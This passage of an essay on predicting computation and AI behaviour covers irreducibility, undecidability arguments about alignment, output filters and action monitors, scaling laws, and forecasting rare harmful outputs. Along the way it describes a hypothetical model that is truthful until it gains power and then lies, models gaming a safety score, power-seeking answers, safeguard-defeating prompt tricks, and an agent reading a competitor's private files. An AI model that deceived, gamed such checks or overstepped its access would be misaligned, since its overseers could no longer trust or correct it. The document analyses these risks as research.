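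These savings are not a shortcut in the strict sense, because the computation still grows in proportion to the length of the forecast, as it does in simulation. GraphCast predicts six hours at a time and feeds each result back in, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 forward passes and a twenty-day forecast would take 80. Each step covers much more time than a simulation step and takes much less computation. The networks also depend on physical simulation, because they are trained on records of past weather that combine observations with a physical model's output.

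Learned weather models need less computation partly because they leave out detail. ECMWF's first operational learned model used a grid spacing of about 28 kilometers, compared with 9 kilometers for its physical model. Training can blur the forecast further. Suppose a storm will bring 10 millimeters of rain to one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast of 10 for one town and 0 for the other has a total squared error of either 0 or 200, an average of 100. A forecast of 5 for both always has an error of 50. A network trained to minimize squared error will therefore predict moderate rain in both towns, even though only one will get rain. Newer models avoid this by producing many different sharp forecasts, which users can use to estimate probabilities.

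Learned weather models succeed at coarse prediction, and they are much more useful than most coarse descriptions of cellular automata. They show that predicting the weather does not require simulating it in fine detail. Their success is still compatible with the atmosphere being computationally irreducible, because an irreducible process can have predictable averages, and nobody scores a weather model on whether it gets the exact state of the atmosphere right. Physical models do not get that right either, so a network can outperform them without reproducing their calculations.

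### Systems that data alone cannot settle

Other learned predictors sometimes outperform neural networks. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko (2024), in *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails*, forecast whether 25-kilometer-wide squares of the Arctic Ocean would have more than 15% ice cover. For 2012 to 2020, their method was more accurate than both a deep network called IceNet and ECMWF's physical seasonal model at every lead time from two to six months. It trained on a laptop in under a second, while IceNet, which has 44 million parameters, took over a day on a graphics processor.

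Their method looks for measurable quantities that change in a simple way even if the system as a whole doesn't. If xₙ is the state at step n, they want a quantity φ and a number λ for which

φ(xₙ) = λⁿ φ(x₀)

at least approximately. Such a quantity has a shortcut, since repeated squaring gives λⁿ. For monthly ice data, one λ is a complex number whose twelfth power is 1, which represents the yearly cycle. Other values of λ slightly smaller than 1 in size represent slow decline. The full set of possible values is called the *spectrum*.

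Colbrook and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the spectrum from data for every system in certain broad classes. One class consists of continuous, reversible motions of a disk that preserve area. For some systems in this class, an algorithm's estimates will never converge to the correct spectrum, even with unlimited samples that each show a state and the state one step later. Choosing samples at random doesn't help, because no randomized method can succeed with a probability above 50% for every system.

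The problem is hard because many systems fit the same finite set of samples. Whenever the algorithm approaches one answer, an adversary can change the motion so that it still fits all the samples so far but gives a different spectrum. By repeating this, the adversary constructs a single system on which the algorithm keeps changing its answer.

An algorithm designed for one known system may still work perfectly. If the motion preserves area and the algorithm is given a bound on how far apart one step can send nearby states, it can learn the spectrum and give error bounds. Even without such information, a procedure exists for all continuous systems, but it requires taking three limits in sequence. For example, the number of samples must go to infinity before the number of measured quantities increases. Nobody can finish an infinite stage, and no rule for stopping early works for every system.

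The theorem limits what a learner can find out when the rule is unknown, even with unlimited computation, whereas irreducibility limits someone who knows the rule but must still do the computation. For example, the first five rows of Rule 30 from one black cell contain all eight patterns of three cells, so anyone who knows that it is an elementary rule can recover it from those rows. More data would add nothing to their knowledge of the rule, and would not reduce the computation needed to find the color of the center cell at a distant step.

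## Predicting the outputs of a trained AI model

A language model's parameters (the numbers set by training) stay fixed while people use it. Anyone with a copy of the model can find its output for a given prompt by running it. Whether the output can be predicted with less computation depends on the stage of the run. Some stages repeat a computation that may have no shortcut, and others depend on information the forecaster doesn't have.

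### The stages of a run

Suppose a company asks a model to find the cheapest supplier of a spare part and place an order. In one forward pass, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After a few hundred tokens, the model writes a search command, and a program runs the search and adds the results to the text. Eventually the model sends an order and a supplier replies.

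| Stage | What repeats | Could irreducibility arise? | Information a forecaster may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass | Nothing | No | The prompt, rounding errors |
| Feeding tokens back in | The forward pass | Yes | The random numbers that pick tokens |
| Tool use | Whatever the tool computes | Yes, in the tool too | Files, search results |
| The outside world | Responses of people and other systems | Yes | Future messages, prices, events |

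A forward pass uses a fixed number of layers, so it has no growing sequence of steps for a shortcut to skip. Wolfram makes a similar argument in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History* (2023), writing that data "ripples once through the system" and that such a shallow computation can't be irreducible.

A language model can give different outputs for the same prompt. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* traces this to small numerical errors that the network amplifies. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008 and then 1.01. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output may then change too. A forecaster who knew the order of the additions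 could reproduce the result, so the obstacle to prediction is missing information.

A language model generates text by repeatedly feeding its tokens back in, a step-by-step process like a cellular automaton's, with the text so far as its state. A single pass through the model has limited depth, but the loop removes this limit if the model can write enough tokens. Wolfram suspects that a sufficiently expanded version of ChatGPT could carry out any computation this way, by listing the successive states of a Turing machine's tape. He thought ChatGPT in practice did almost exclusively "quite shallow" computation, but he wrote this before companies began training models to write long chains of thought.

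When a model uses tools, its output can depend on computations that are hard to predict. Suppose a user asks for the color of rule 30's center cell at any step they choose, and the model runs a short program to find it. If the model always reports the right color, predicting its answer requires computing that color, and the best known methods for doing so essentially simulate rule 30.

When a model interacts with the outside world, the main obstacle to predicting its outputs is usually missing information. Even with unlimited computation, a forecaster can't know what a customer will type tomorrow. Errors also compound, because an agent that opens a different file than predicted reads different text afterwards. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) similarly notes that an agent's actions shape its later prompts.

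### The argument from irreducibility

In his 2023 essay, Wolfram argues that no set of rules can guarantee that an AI will "never do anything bad" if the behavior of the AI or its environment is irreducible. Looking inside the system won't help, because explaining what happened would require tracing every step. The only systematic way to avoid surprises is to make the system reducible, which means giving up the full power of computation.

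Wolfram's *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, published in July 2026, extends the argument to trained networks. He thinks training assembles "lumps of irreducible computation" that happen to meet the training objective, and that some of this irreducibility can always "spurt out" as unexpected behavior. His evidence comes mostly from very small programs. For example, one three-state Turing machine correctly adds 1 to every number from 0 to 6, but given 7 it returns 9 instead of 8.

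That machine is a poor example of irreducibility, because its errors follow a simple pattern. They occur at 7, 15, 23 and every eighth number after that, and a formula gives their size. The errors would surprise anyone who had tested only the numbers up to 6, because that is too few cases to show the pattern.

Wolfram also argues, reasonably, that a program is worth running only if we can't foresee everything it will do, but a guarantee has to cover only one property. For example, we can prove that a sorting program always puts names in alphabetical order without knowing which name will come first. Wolfram describes a cellular automaton that doubles the length of any starting block. Its patterns look complicated, yet he shows that it always doubles the block. He accepts that every irreducible system has some predictable features and that the property we care about may be one of them. Irreducibility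 therefore doesn't rule out a guarantee of safe behavior. No one has proved either that a large language model will behave safely or that its behavior is irreducible.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarizes an article in which computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy combines irreducibility with Rice's theorem to argue that complex AI systems are inherently unpredictable. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) presents a shorter proof for a *superintelligence*, a system smarter than any person. A person who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would therefore be just as smart, which contradicts the definition.

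This proof doesn't account for the time prediction takes. With a chess program's code, a pencil and enough time, a weak player can work out every move the program will make without becoming a strong player in any ordinary sense, but can't do so quickly. The proof also doesn't rule out statistical forecasts, as the paper acknowledges. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) likewise acknowledges that people may predict the overall outcome of a smarter system's actions but not all the steps. For example, the weak player can be confident of losing to the chess program without knowing how it will win.

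### Arvan's argument from finite tests

The philosopher Marcus Arvan reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning irreducibility. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he points out that a model might have learned to tell humans the truth, or to tell the truth only until it gains power over humanity at a certain time, and then lie. The results of every test before that time would fit both rules, so Arvan concludes that no test can show which one the model has learned. He thinks research into a model's inner workings can't settle it either, because that evidence also comes from a tiny share of possible situations.

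Arvan overstates the number of possible prompts when he calls the set "uncountably large". Prompts are finite strings, so one could list them in order, and a model that accepts only a limited number of tokens has finitely many. A model can also learn only finitely many functions. By his estimate ChatGPT has 1.75 trillion parameters, and if each takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^(28 trillion) possible settings. But his argument still holds, because no laboratory could test more than a tiny fraction of these possibilities.

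The argument's main weakness is that it applies to any device. Every sum a pocket calculator has done fits the rule "add correctly until 2040, then add 1 to every answer". We reject this rule because engineers know the calculator's circuit and can see that it contains no clock. With a language model, researchers have all the parameters but understand only part of what they do. So the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn enough from the parameters to rule out the bad function, which counting test cases doesn't settle.

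Arvan's problem is about identifying an unknown rule, as are the limits on learning a system's spectrum from samples. The problem would therefore remain even if there were a perfect shortcut for computing the model's behavior.

### Finite models and undecidable questions

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies Rice's theorem to AI and concludes that no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary model's outputs meet a given standard. It therefore recommends building models from operations already proved to meet the standard and guaranteeing that the model always halts.

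The theorem covers all possible programs, but a deployed AI model is one particular program that accepts a limited number of tokens and generates a limited number, so it always halts. If there are 100,000 different tokens and a prompt has 1,000 of them, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. As with a finite ring of cells, checking every case would settle any precise question about the outputs, but there are too many cases for anyone to finish.

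Limits on length matter in the same way for filters that check a model's outputs. A perfect filter would block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for a model that can produce every finite string, such a filter exists only if an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many are forbidden, so a perfect filter exists, though finding it may be impractical.

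The theorem also sets no minimum on a filter's average error. For any fixed distribution of outputs, some finite list covers all but a tiny share of what the model produces. The list may include forbidden outputs, but a filter that passes only the permitted ones on it never lets a forbidden output through, and the model rarely produces a permitted output that the filter blocks.

Exact control of an AI model's tool use may not require any prediction. Suppose a company forbids its purchasing agent to make payments over $1,000. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce such a ban perfectly if it can check every action before it happens and block it. The monitor would not help if each action looked harmless and the danger lay in the contents of a file the agent wrote.

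Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that finiteness does not make an AGI's alignment verifiable. He accepts that any question about one fixed finite system is decidable but says answering it can be intractable. He also uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every logical statement whether it holds in all finite structures. In his view, a general AI needs a guarantee that covers all finite systems because it may rewrite itself into a different one.

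His objection sets too high a standard for a model whose parameters stay fixed. A proof about one model doesn't have to cover every finite system, just as a proof that one program halts doesn't have to solve the halting problem. The objection is stronger for systems that retrain themselves or write their own successors, because a guarantee for today's model may not cover the next one. Even then, a developer could allow only changes proven safe, though this would mean rejecting some safe changes that lack a proof.

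Universality also does not show that a typical run is hard to predict. A language model that can imitate any Turing machine when given a suitable prompt may still be used almost entirely for emails and summaries. Wolfram suggests that ordinary text is fairly predictable. In Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), he says language models have shown that language is "easier to predict than we thought", and contrasts it with scientific problems, where irreducibility limits prediction.

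### Possibilities that cannot be listed

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls a system *unprestatable* if nobody can list its possible outcomes in advance. A lottery is unpredictable but not unprestatable, because we can list every possible draw. Kauffman argues that biological evolution is unprestatable because organisms keep creating new functions and new ways to live. Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, find current AI unpredictable to some extent but not unprestatable. They classify the evolution of the biosphere and some human art as unprestatable, and conclude that there are limits to what AI can invent.

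*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (Palessandro, 2026) examines mathematically whether we can state in advance which variables a future description of a system will need. For a finite deterministic system with known rules, we always can in principle, because there are only finitely many ways to group its states and its history eventually repeats. This is not possible for some infinite systems. Palessandro constructs one in which, even with a complete list of candidate variables, deciding whether a given variable will ever matter is equivalent to the halting problem.

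In this strict sense, a fixed model with limited input and output is prestatable. But so is a novelist who writes at most a million characters, since we can describe all possible novels up to that length in advance. If human art is unprestatable because its meanings and uses can't be listed, then listing a model's possible outputs doesn't show that its work is any different. Whether something is prestatable is also separate from whether it is irreducible, since Rule 30's center cell can only be black or white but is still hard to predict.

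### Speculative decoding

Predicting a large model's next tokens with little computation can speed up text generation. The large model normally runs one forward pass for each token, and it spends much of each pass moving its parameters from memory to the processor. Checking five proposed tokens in one pass therefore takes little longer than generating one. In *speculative decoding*, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together.

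The check leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged. Suppose the small model gives the next word a 60% chance of being "cat" and a 40% chance of being "dog", while the large model gives 30% and 70%. If the small model drafts "dog", the large model always accepts it, because "dog" has a higher probability under the large model. If the small model drafts "cat", the large model accepts it half the time, because 30% is half of 60%, and otherwise writes "dog" instead. "Cat" then appears in 60% × ½ = 30% of cases and "dog" in the other 70%, which match the large model's probabilities.

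In this example the large model accepts 70% of drafts. In general, if it accepts each token with probability α and the small model drafts k tokens at a time, the expected number of tokens per check is

1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − α)

This assumes that α is the same for every token and that acceptances are independent. The sum starts with 1 because the large model always adds one token, either replacing the first rejected draft or following the last accepted one. With α = 0.8 and k = 4, the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096, or about 3.4 tokens per check. If each drafted token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, a round takes as long as 1.2 passes, and text appears about 2.8 times as fast. A check can't yield more than 1/(1 − α) = 5 tokens on average, however many tokens the small model drafts.

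Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google, who introduced the method in 2022, tested it on translation. A model with 77 million parameters drafted tokens for one with 11 billion. When the large model always chose its most likely token, the acceptance rate was 75% and the output came 3.4 times as fast. With random sampling, the acceptance rate was 62% and the output came 2.6 times as fast. Even a table that predicted each token from the one before it had an acceptance rate of about 20%.

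Newer systems draft more accurately. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model drafted one extra token per pass and accepted 85% to 90% of these tokens, which made generation 1.8 times as fast. In 2025 the EAGLE-3 paper reported generation up to 6.5 times as fast, but throughput only 1.38 times as high when a server handled 64 requests at once, because the processor then had less idle capacity. Both systems draft from the large model's own internal values, so part of the prediction comes from computation the large model has already done.

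Speculative decoding saves time but usually increases the total work, because the large model still processes every token in the final text as well as the rejected drafts. The speedup is also a constant factor, so it isn't a shortcut by the definition used here.

Acceptance rates give some evidence of how well a small model can predict a large model's output without running the large model, but less than they seem to. If the acceptance rate α is 0.8 and the small model runs without correction, the chance that the large model would have accepted all of the next 100 tokens is 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. When tokens are sampled at random, acceptance also doesn't mean that the small model guessed the token the large model would have chosen. Two identical models accept all of each other's drafts, but if both give "cat" and "dog" even odds, their separate choices match only half the time.

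### Reading the answer early

A forecaster often needs only the final answer, not the exact text. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before answering, and researchers have tested how early the answer can be predicted. One method interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately. Another uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from the network's activations (the values its units take during a run). On questions with four options, random guessing gives 25% accuracy. A stricter baseline is the model's own answer without any chain of thought, which takes little compute to get.

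Xin Liu and Lu Wang found in 2025 that on mathematics problems, models typically reached their final answer after about 60% of the reasoning steps. The same year, Anqi Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether an intermediate answer was correct. Stopping the model when the probe assigned a high probability to the answer being correct reduced the number of tokens by 24% without lowering accuracy. Anum Afzal and colleagues used activations to predict whether a chain of thought would succeed before the model had written any of it. Their probe was more accurate than a text classifier applied to the model's written tokens.

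The savings depend heavily on the question. In 2026 Siddharth Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU mostly tests recall of facts, while GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions that take several steps. Stopping a model's reasoning once a probe was confident of its answer saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU but only 30% on GPQA Diamond, with similar accuracy. The models backtracked almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted sharply, which suggests that they really had been undecided.

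These results show that a good deal of written reasoning comes after the answer is predictable. The large model still has to run until the probe is confident, and the results don't show that the reduction in computation grows with the length of the run. The reduction is smaller on harder questions, as we would expect if the model needs the extra steps to find the answer. This is weak evidence of irreducibility, though, because a better probe might find the answer sooner.

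Stopping a model early can also change its answers while leaving its accuracy about the same. If, out of 1,000 answers, stopping early turns 20 right ones wrong and 20 wrong ones right, accuracy is unchanged, but using the early answers to predict the full-length ones gives 40 wrong forecasts. These are probably cases where the model would have changed its answer late, and they may be the ones a forecaster cares about most.

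Averages are even less informative when the important outcome is rare. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's data in 50 of 100,000 runs. A forecaster who always predicts "no deletion" is right 99.95% of the time but catches none of the deletions. A probe that flags 30 of the 50 deletions, along with 500 other runs, is right only 99.48% of the time, but the company could stop those 30 deletions by checking the 530 flagged runs.

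## Forecasting an AI system's capabilities and rare failures

Many decisions about an AI system depend on its behavior across many outputs rather than on any single one. A company wants to know how good a larger model will be on average when deciding whether to train it, and how bad the worst of its billions of answers will be when deciding whether to release it.

### Scaling laws

A language model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text. For each token of a test text, we take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token and drop the minus sign. The loss is the average of these numbers. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates the loss to a model's size, data or training compute. Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, quote a law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020. For a model with N parameters, it is

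L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.075

| Parameters | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.79 | 6% |
| 1 billion | 2.35 | 10% |
| 10 billion | 1.98 | 14% |
| 100 billion | 1.66 | 19% |

Each tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^−0.075, or about 0.84. Someone who had trained only the two smallest models could calculate this ratio from those models' losses and predict a loss of 2.35 × 0.84² = 1.66 for the largest.

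By this formula, halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. Coveney and Succi conclude that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science. But they concede that loss is a poor measure of quality, because a slightly wrong guess about the next word often doesn't matter. A slow fall in loss therefore doesn't show that a model's useful abilities improve slowly.

The formula also can't hold forever, since it implies that a large enough model would predict text perfectly. Later fits add a constant c for the part of the text that no model can predict:

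L(C) = aC^(−b) + c

Here C is the training compute. Researchers call the constant c the irreducible loss, which is unrelated to computational irreducibility. The constant makes a large difference to long extrapolations. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, have losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.25. Each tenfold increase halves the excess over 2, so with c = 2 the formula predicts a loss of 2.02 for a model with 10,000 times the compute of the third. A power law without a constant, fitted to the last two models, predicts 1.48.

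OpenAI used a formula with such a constant to predict GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code that was not in the training data. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any results from the run. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI called the prediction highly accurate. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Other abilities were harder to predict. For example, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a test of judging whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

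### Scores on particular tasks

Even when a model's loss is predictable, its performance on a particular task often isn't. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%) as loss fell. On the rest, it got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

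The 39% figure applies to one set of experiments, and other experiments can give different results for the same task. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, had an irregular curve in the study that Lourie and colleagues re-examined but a clean one in another study, which used a different number of answer choices. The second study showed no trend on another test, BoolQ, but only because its models had such similar losses.

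Forecasters have nothing to extrapolate when every small model scores close to zero. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models hints, such as a worked solution with some of its words hidden. Even weak models then solve some problems, and accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help. Apart from a minimum score for very weak models, their formula is

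accuracy = L + (A − L) σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

In this formula, C is the logarithm of either training compute or model size, H is the hint level, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. L and A are the lower and upper limits of accuracy. The researchers fit the formula to small models at many hint levels, then set H to zero to predict a large model's score without hints.

One test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with hints from a stronger model that had seen the solutions and influenced each token. The forecast with hints, based on models with at most a thousandth of the target's compute, came within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%. An ordinary fit to the same models missed by 13 points. Across several model families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. But the main comparison left out cases where every model scored above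 zero, which are the easiest for the ordinary method. Hints also require a worked solution to every problem.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the formula with a neural network. The network takes a model's accuracy during the first 20% of a training run and predicts its accuracy for the rest. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for fitted S-shaped curves, even though the curves used the true later losses. Predicting the rest of a run is easier than predicting the scores of a larger model that nobody has started to train.

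A third approach predicts the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted this upper boundary to thousands of models and checked it against later releases. On four of six tasks, the share of later models within the boundary differed from the expected share by less than 2%. But in mathematics the boundary kept rising, so a boundary fitted to older models would have been too low for newer ones.

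### How a smooth average can hide sudden changes

A skill can appear suddenly without a visible change in the loss. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and a model that learns it raises the probability it gives those tokens from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.01, but the average over all tokens falls by less than 0.0005. If a thousand such skills appear at different model sizes, the average can fall smoothly even though each skill appears suddenly.

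Some jumps come from how a test is scored. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if all of them are right. If errors are independent and the model gets each step right 50% of the time, it solves about 0.1% of problems. At 80% per step it solves about 11%, and at 95% about 60%. A score that gave credit for each step would rise gradually. Lourie and colleagues note that changing the measure removes some sudden jumps but not all of them.

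Chance in training also produces jumps. A number called the *seed* determines a model's random starting parameters and the order of its training examples. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks and found that, at the same size, some seeds led to success and others to failure. The share of successful seeds changed gradually with model size. Suppose the chance of success at four successive sizes is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. A researcher who trains one model of each size might see two failures followed by two successes and conclude that the skill appears suddenly at the third size.

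Training several models of each size makes forecasts more accurate. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one seed for each amount of compute, their GSM8K forecasts were off by 10.2 points on average, compared with 3.3 when they averaged over several seeds. The seed, the data and the training program largely determine whether a model will learn a skill, but nobody knows how to use them to predict this without training the model.

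### A steady index and forecasts that were too low

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model scores each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch estimated that the highest score had grown by 14 points a year since September 2024.

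This steadiness is recent. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Someone who extended the earlier rate from April 2024 to September 2026 would have been about 17 points too low, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The trend depends on how much companies spend and what researchers discover, so it could change again.

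Experts' forecasts for particular benchmarks have also been too low. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, specialists gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experienced forecasters with good records gave a 2.3% chance. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) concludes from more recent benchmark results that the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

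The shape of benchmark curves may explain part of this error. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, a steady rise in ability barely changes the score on a hard benchmark at first and then raises it quickly. A forecaster who extends the slow early part in a straight line will underestimate later scores.

### Rare failures

Averages are of little use for predicting rare failures. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts from users would include about a hundred.

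A model can also answer the same prompt safely most of the time and harmfully on occasion. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

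Angell and colleagues estimated such small probabilities with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples by altering each model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of an answer. They also found that ordinary rewording can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording may not apply to another.

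Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict the worst prompt in a much larger set. If p is the probability that a prompt produces the harmful behavior, they give the prompt the score

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a higher risk. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. The method assumes that, for the highest scores,

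log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n prompts, the highest score should be near the value that one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign in front of b.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The first two rows come from a test with 1,000 prompts, and the other two extend the line:

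| Share of prompts with a higher score | Score | Probability of harmful behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, which studies the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three types. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high value x is about e^(−(x−μ)/β), where μ and β are constants, so the logarithm of that chance is approximately a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues support the choice of the Gumbel type only with an informal analogy to scaling laws for loss, so the main evidence for the method is its results.

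The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to predict the highest probability of a particular harmful sentence across 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more. Forecasts from a bell curve fitted to all the test scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

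In another test, the method predicted how likely a model given many different instructions about its role was to choose bad answers, such as seeking power, on multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.14 on the questions where a forecast matters most, which are those where no instruction in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not.

Many small risks can add up to a large one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk. Their forecasts from tests with 1,000 prompts had an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

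### When the extrapolation must fail

The method works only if the straight line continues far beyond the test data. The forecast is too low if high scores become rare more slowly than the line implies, and too high if they become rare more quickly. Ten scores provide little evidence of whether the line bends further out. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so their results don't show that the line continues from a thousand prompts to a billion.

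The test must also contain the kinds of prompts that cause the worst failures. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 uses a trick that always defeats the model's safeguards. A test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including the trick, while a million prompts from users will include it about ten times. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common prompts can succeed. The same is true if attackers invent a trick after the test.

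This weakness also appears with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from a collection of user conversations and measured the probability that a model's answer began with an offensive word. The straight-line forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers change the model to make its failures easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords. A model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. The researchers checked for this in a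 version of the game with stricter instructions. In 8,064 longer answers, the original model revealed the password 388 times and the retrained one never did. These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the training needs examples of the kinds of prompts that will cause failures.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Knowing a system's goal can make a forecast possible without extrapolation. In his essay *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a game between Garry Kasparov, then one of the world's best chess players, and a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to predict either player's moves and would guess the same move for both. But he can predict that the game will probably end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won.

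Chess ratings quantify such predictions. Under the standard formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91. The formula requires almost no computation and no knowledge of the moves, but it does not predict how any particular game will go.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict the turns and doesn't need to know where the drive starts, but he can predict that they will arrive. To do so, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. He contrasts this with simulating the solar system step by step, and with a formula that would give the position, at every step, of a coin that turns over every minute.

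The probabilities of both players' moves in every possible chess position would determine Kasparov's chance of winning. Nobody could list all those positions, but we don't need the list if we know that he is trying to win. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* at the forum LessWrong overstates the need to know his goal by comparing him with a pinball machine. If we know the chance that the ball goes left or right at each point, we can prove that it will reach the bottom. The commenter argues that the probabilities of Kasparov's choices would not be enough to predict a win without knowing his goal.

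Knowing a player's skill is much less helpful for predicting results when the player's goal is uncertain. Suppose a strong player wins 99% of games when trying to win and 1% when trying to lose, and we think the two goals are equally likely. Our forecast is a 50% chance of winning, and it would still be 50% if the player were stronger. Ratings predict results because almost everyone in rated games is trying to win. In Arvan's example from the previous section, a model might have learned to tell the truth always or only until it gains power. Greater ability would make the model more effective in either case, but we could not infer from that ability which rule it had learned.

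Even if we know an AI system's goal, we can predict only the results that the goal covers. If a purchasing agent is capable and is really trying to find the cheapest spare part, we can expect it to order one at a good price. But to predict whether it will read a competitor's private files to find that price, we would also need to know what else it is trying to achieve or avoid.

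## Compressing a model's behavior into a simple theory

A theory of a system is more useful when it is short and when predictions can be drawn from it quickly. Rule 30 has a tiny theory that seems slow to use, whereas a large language model runs quickly but takes billions of numbers to describe.

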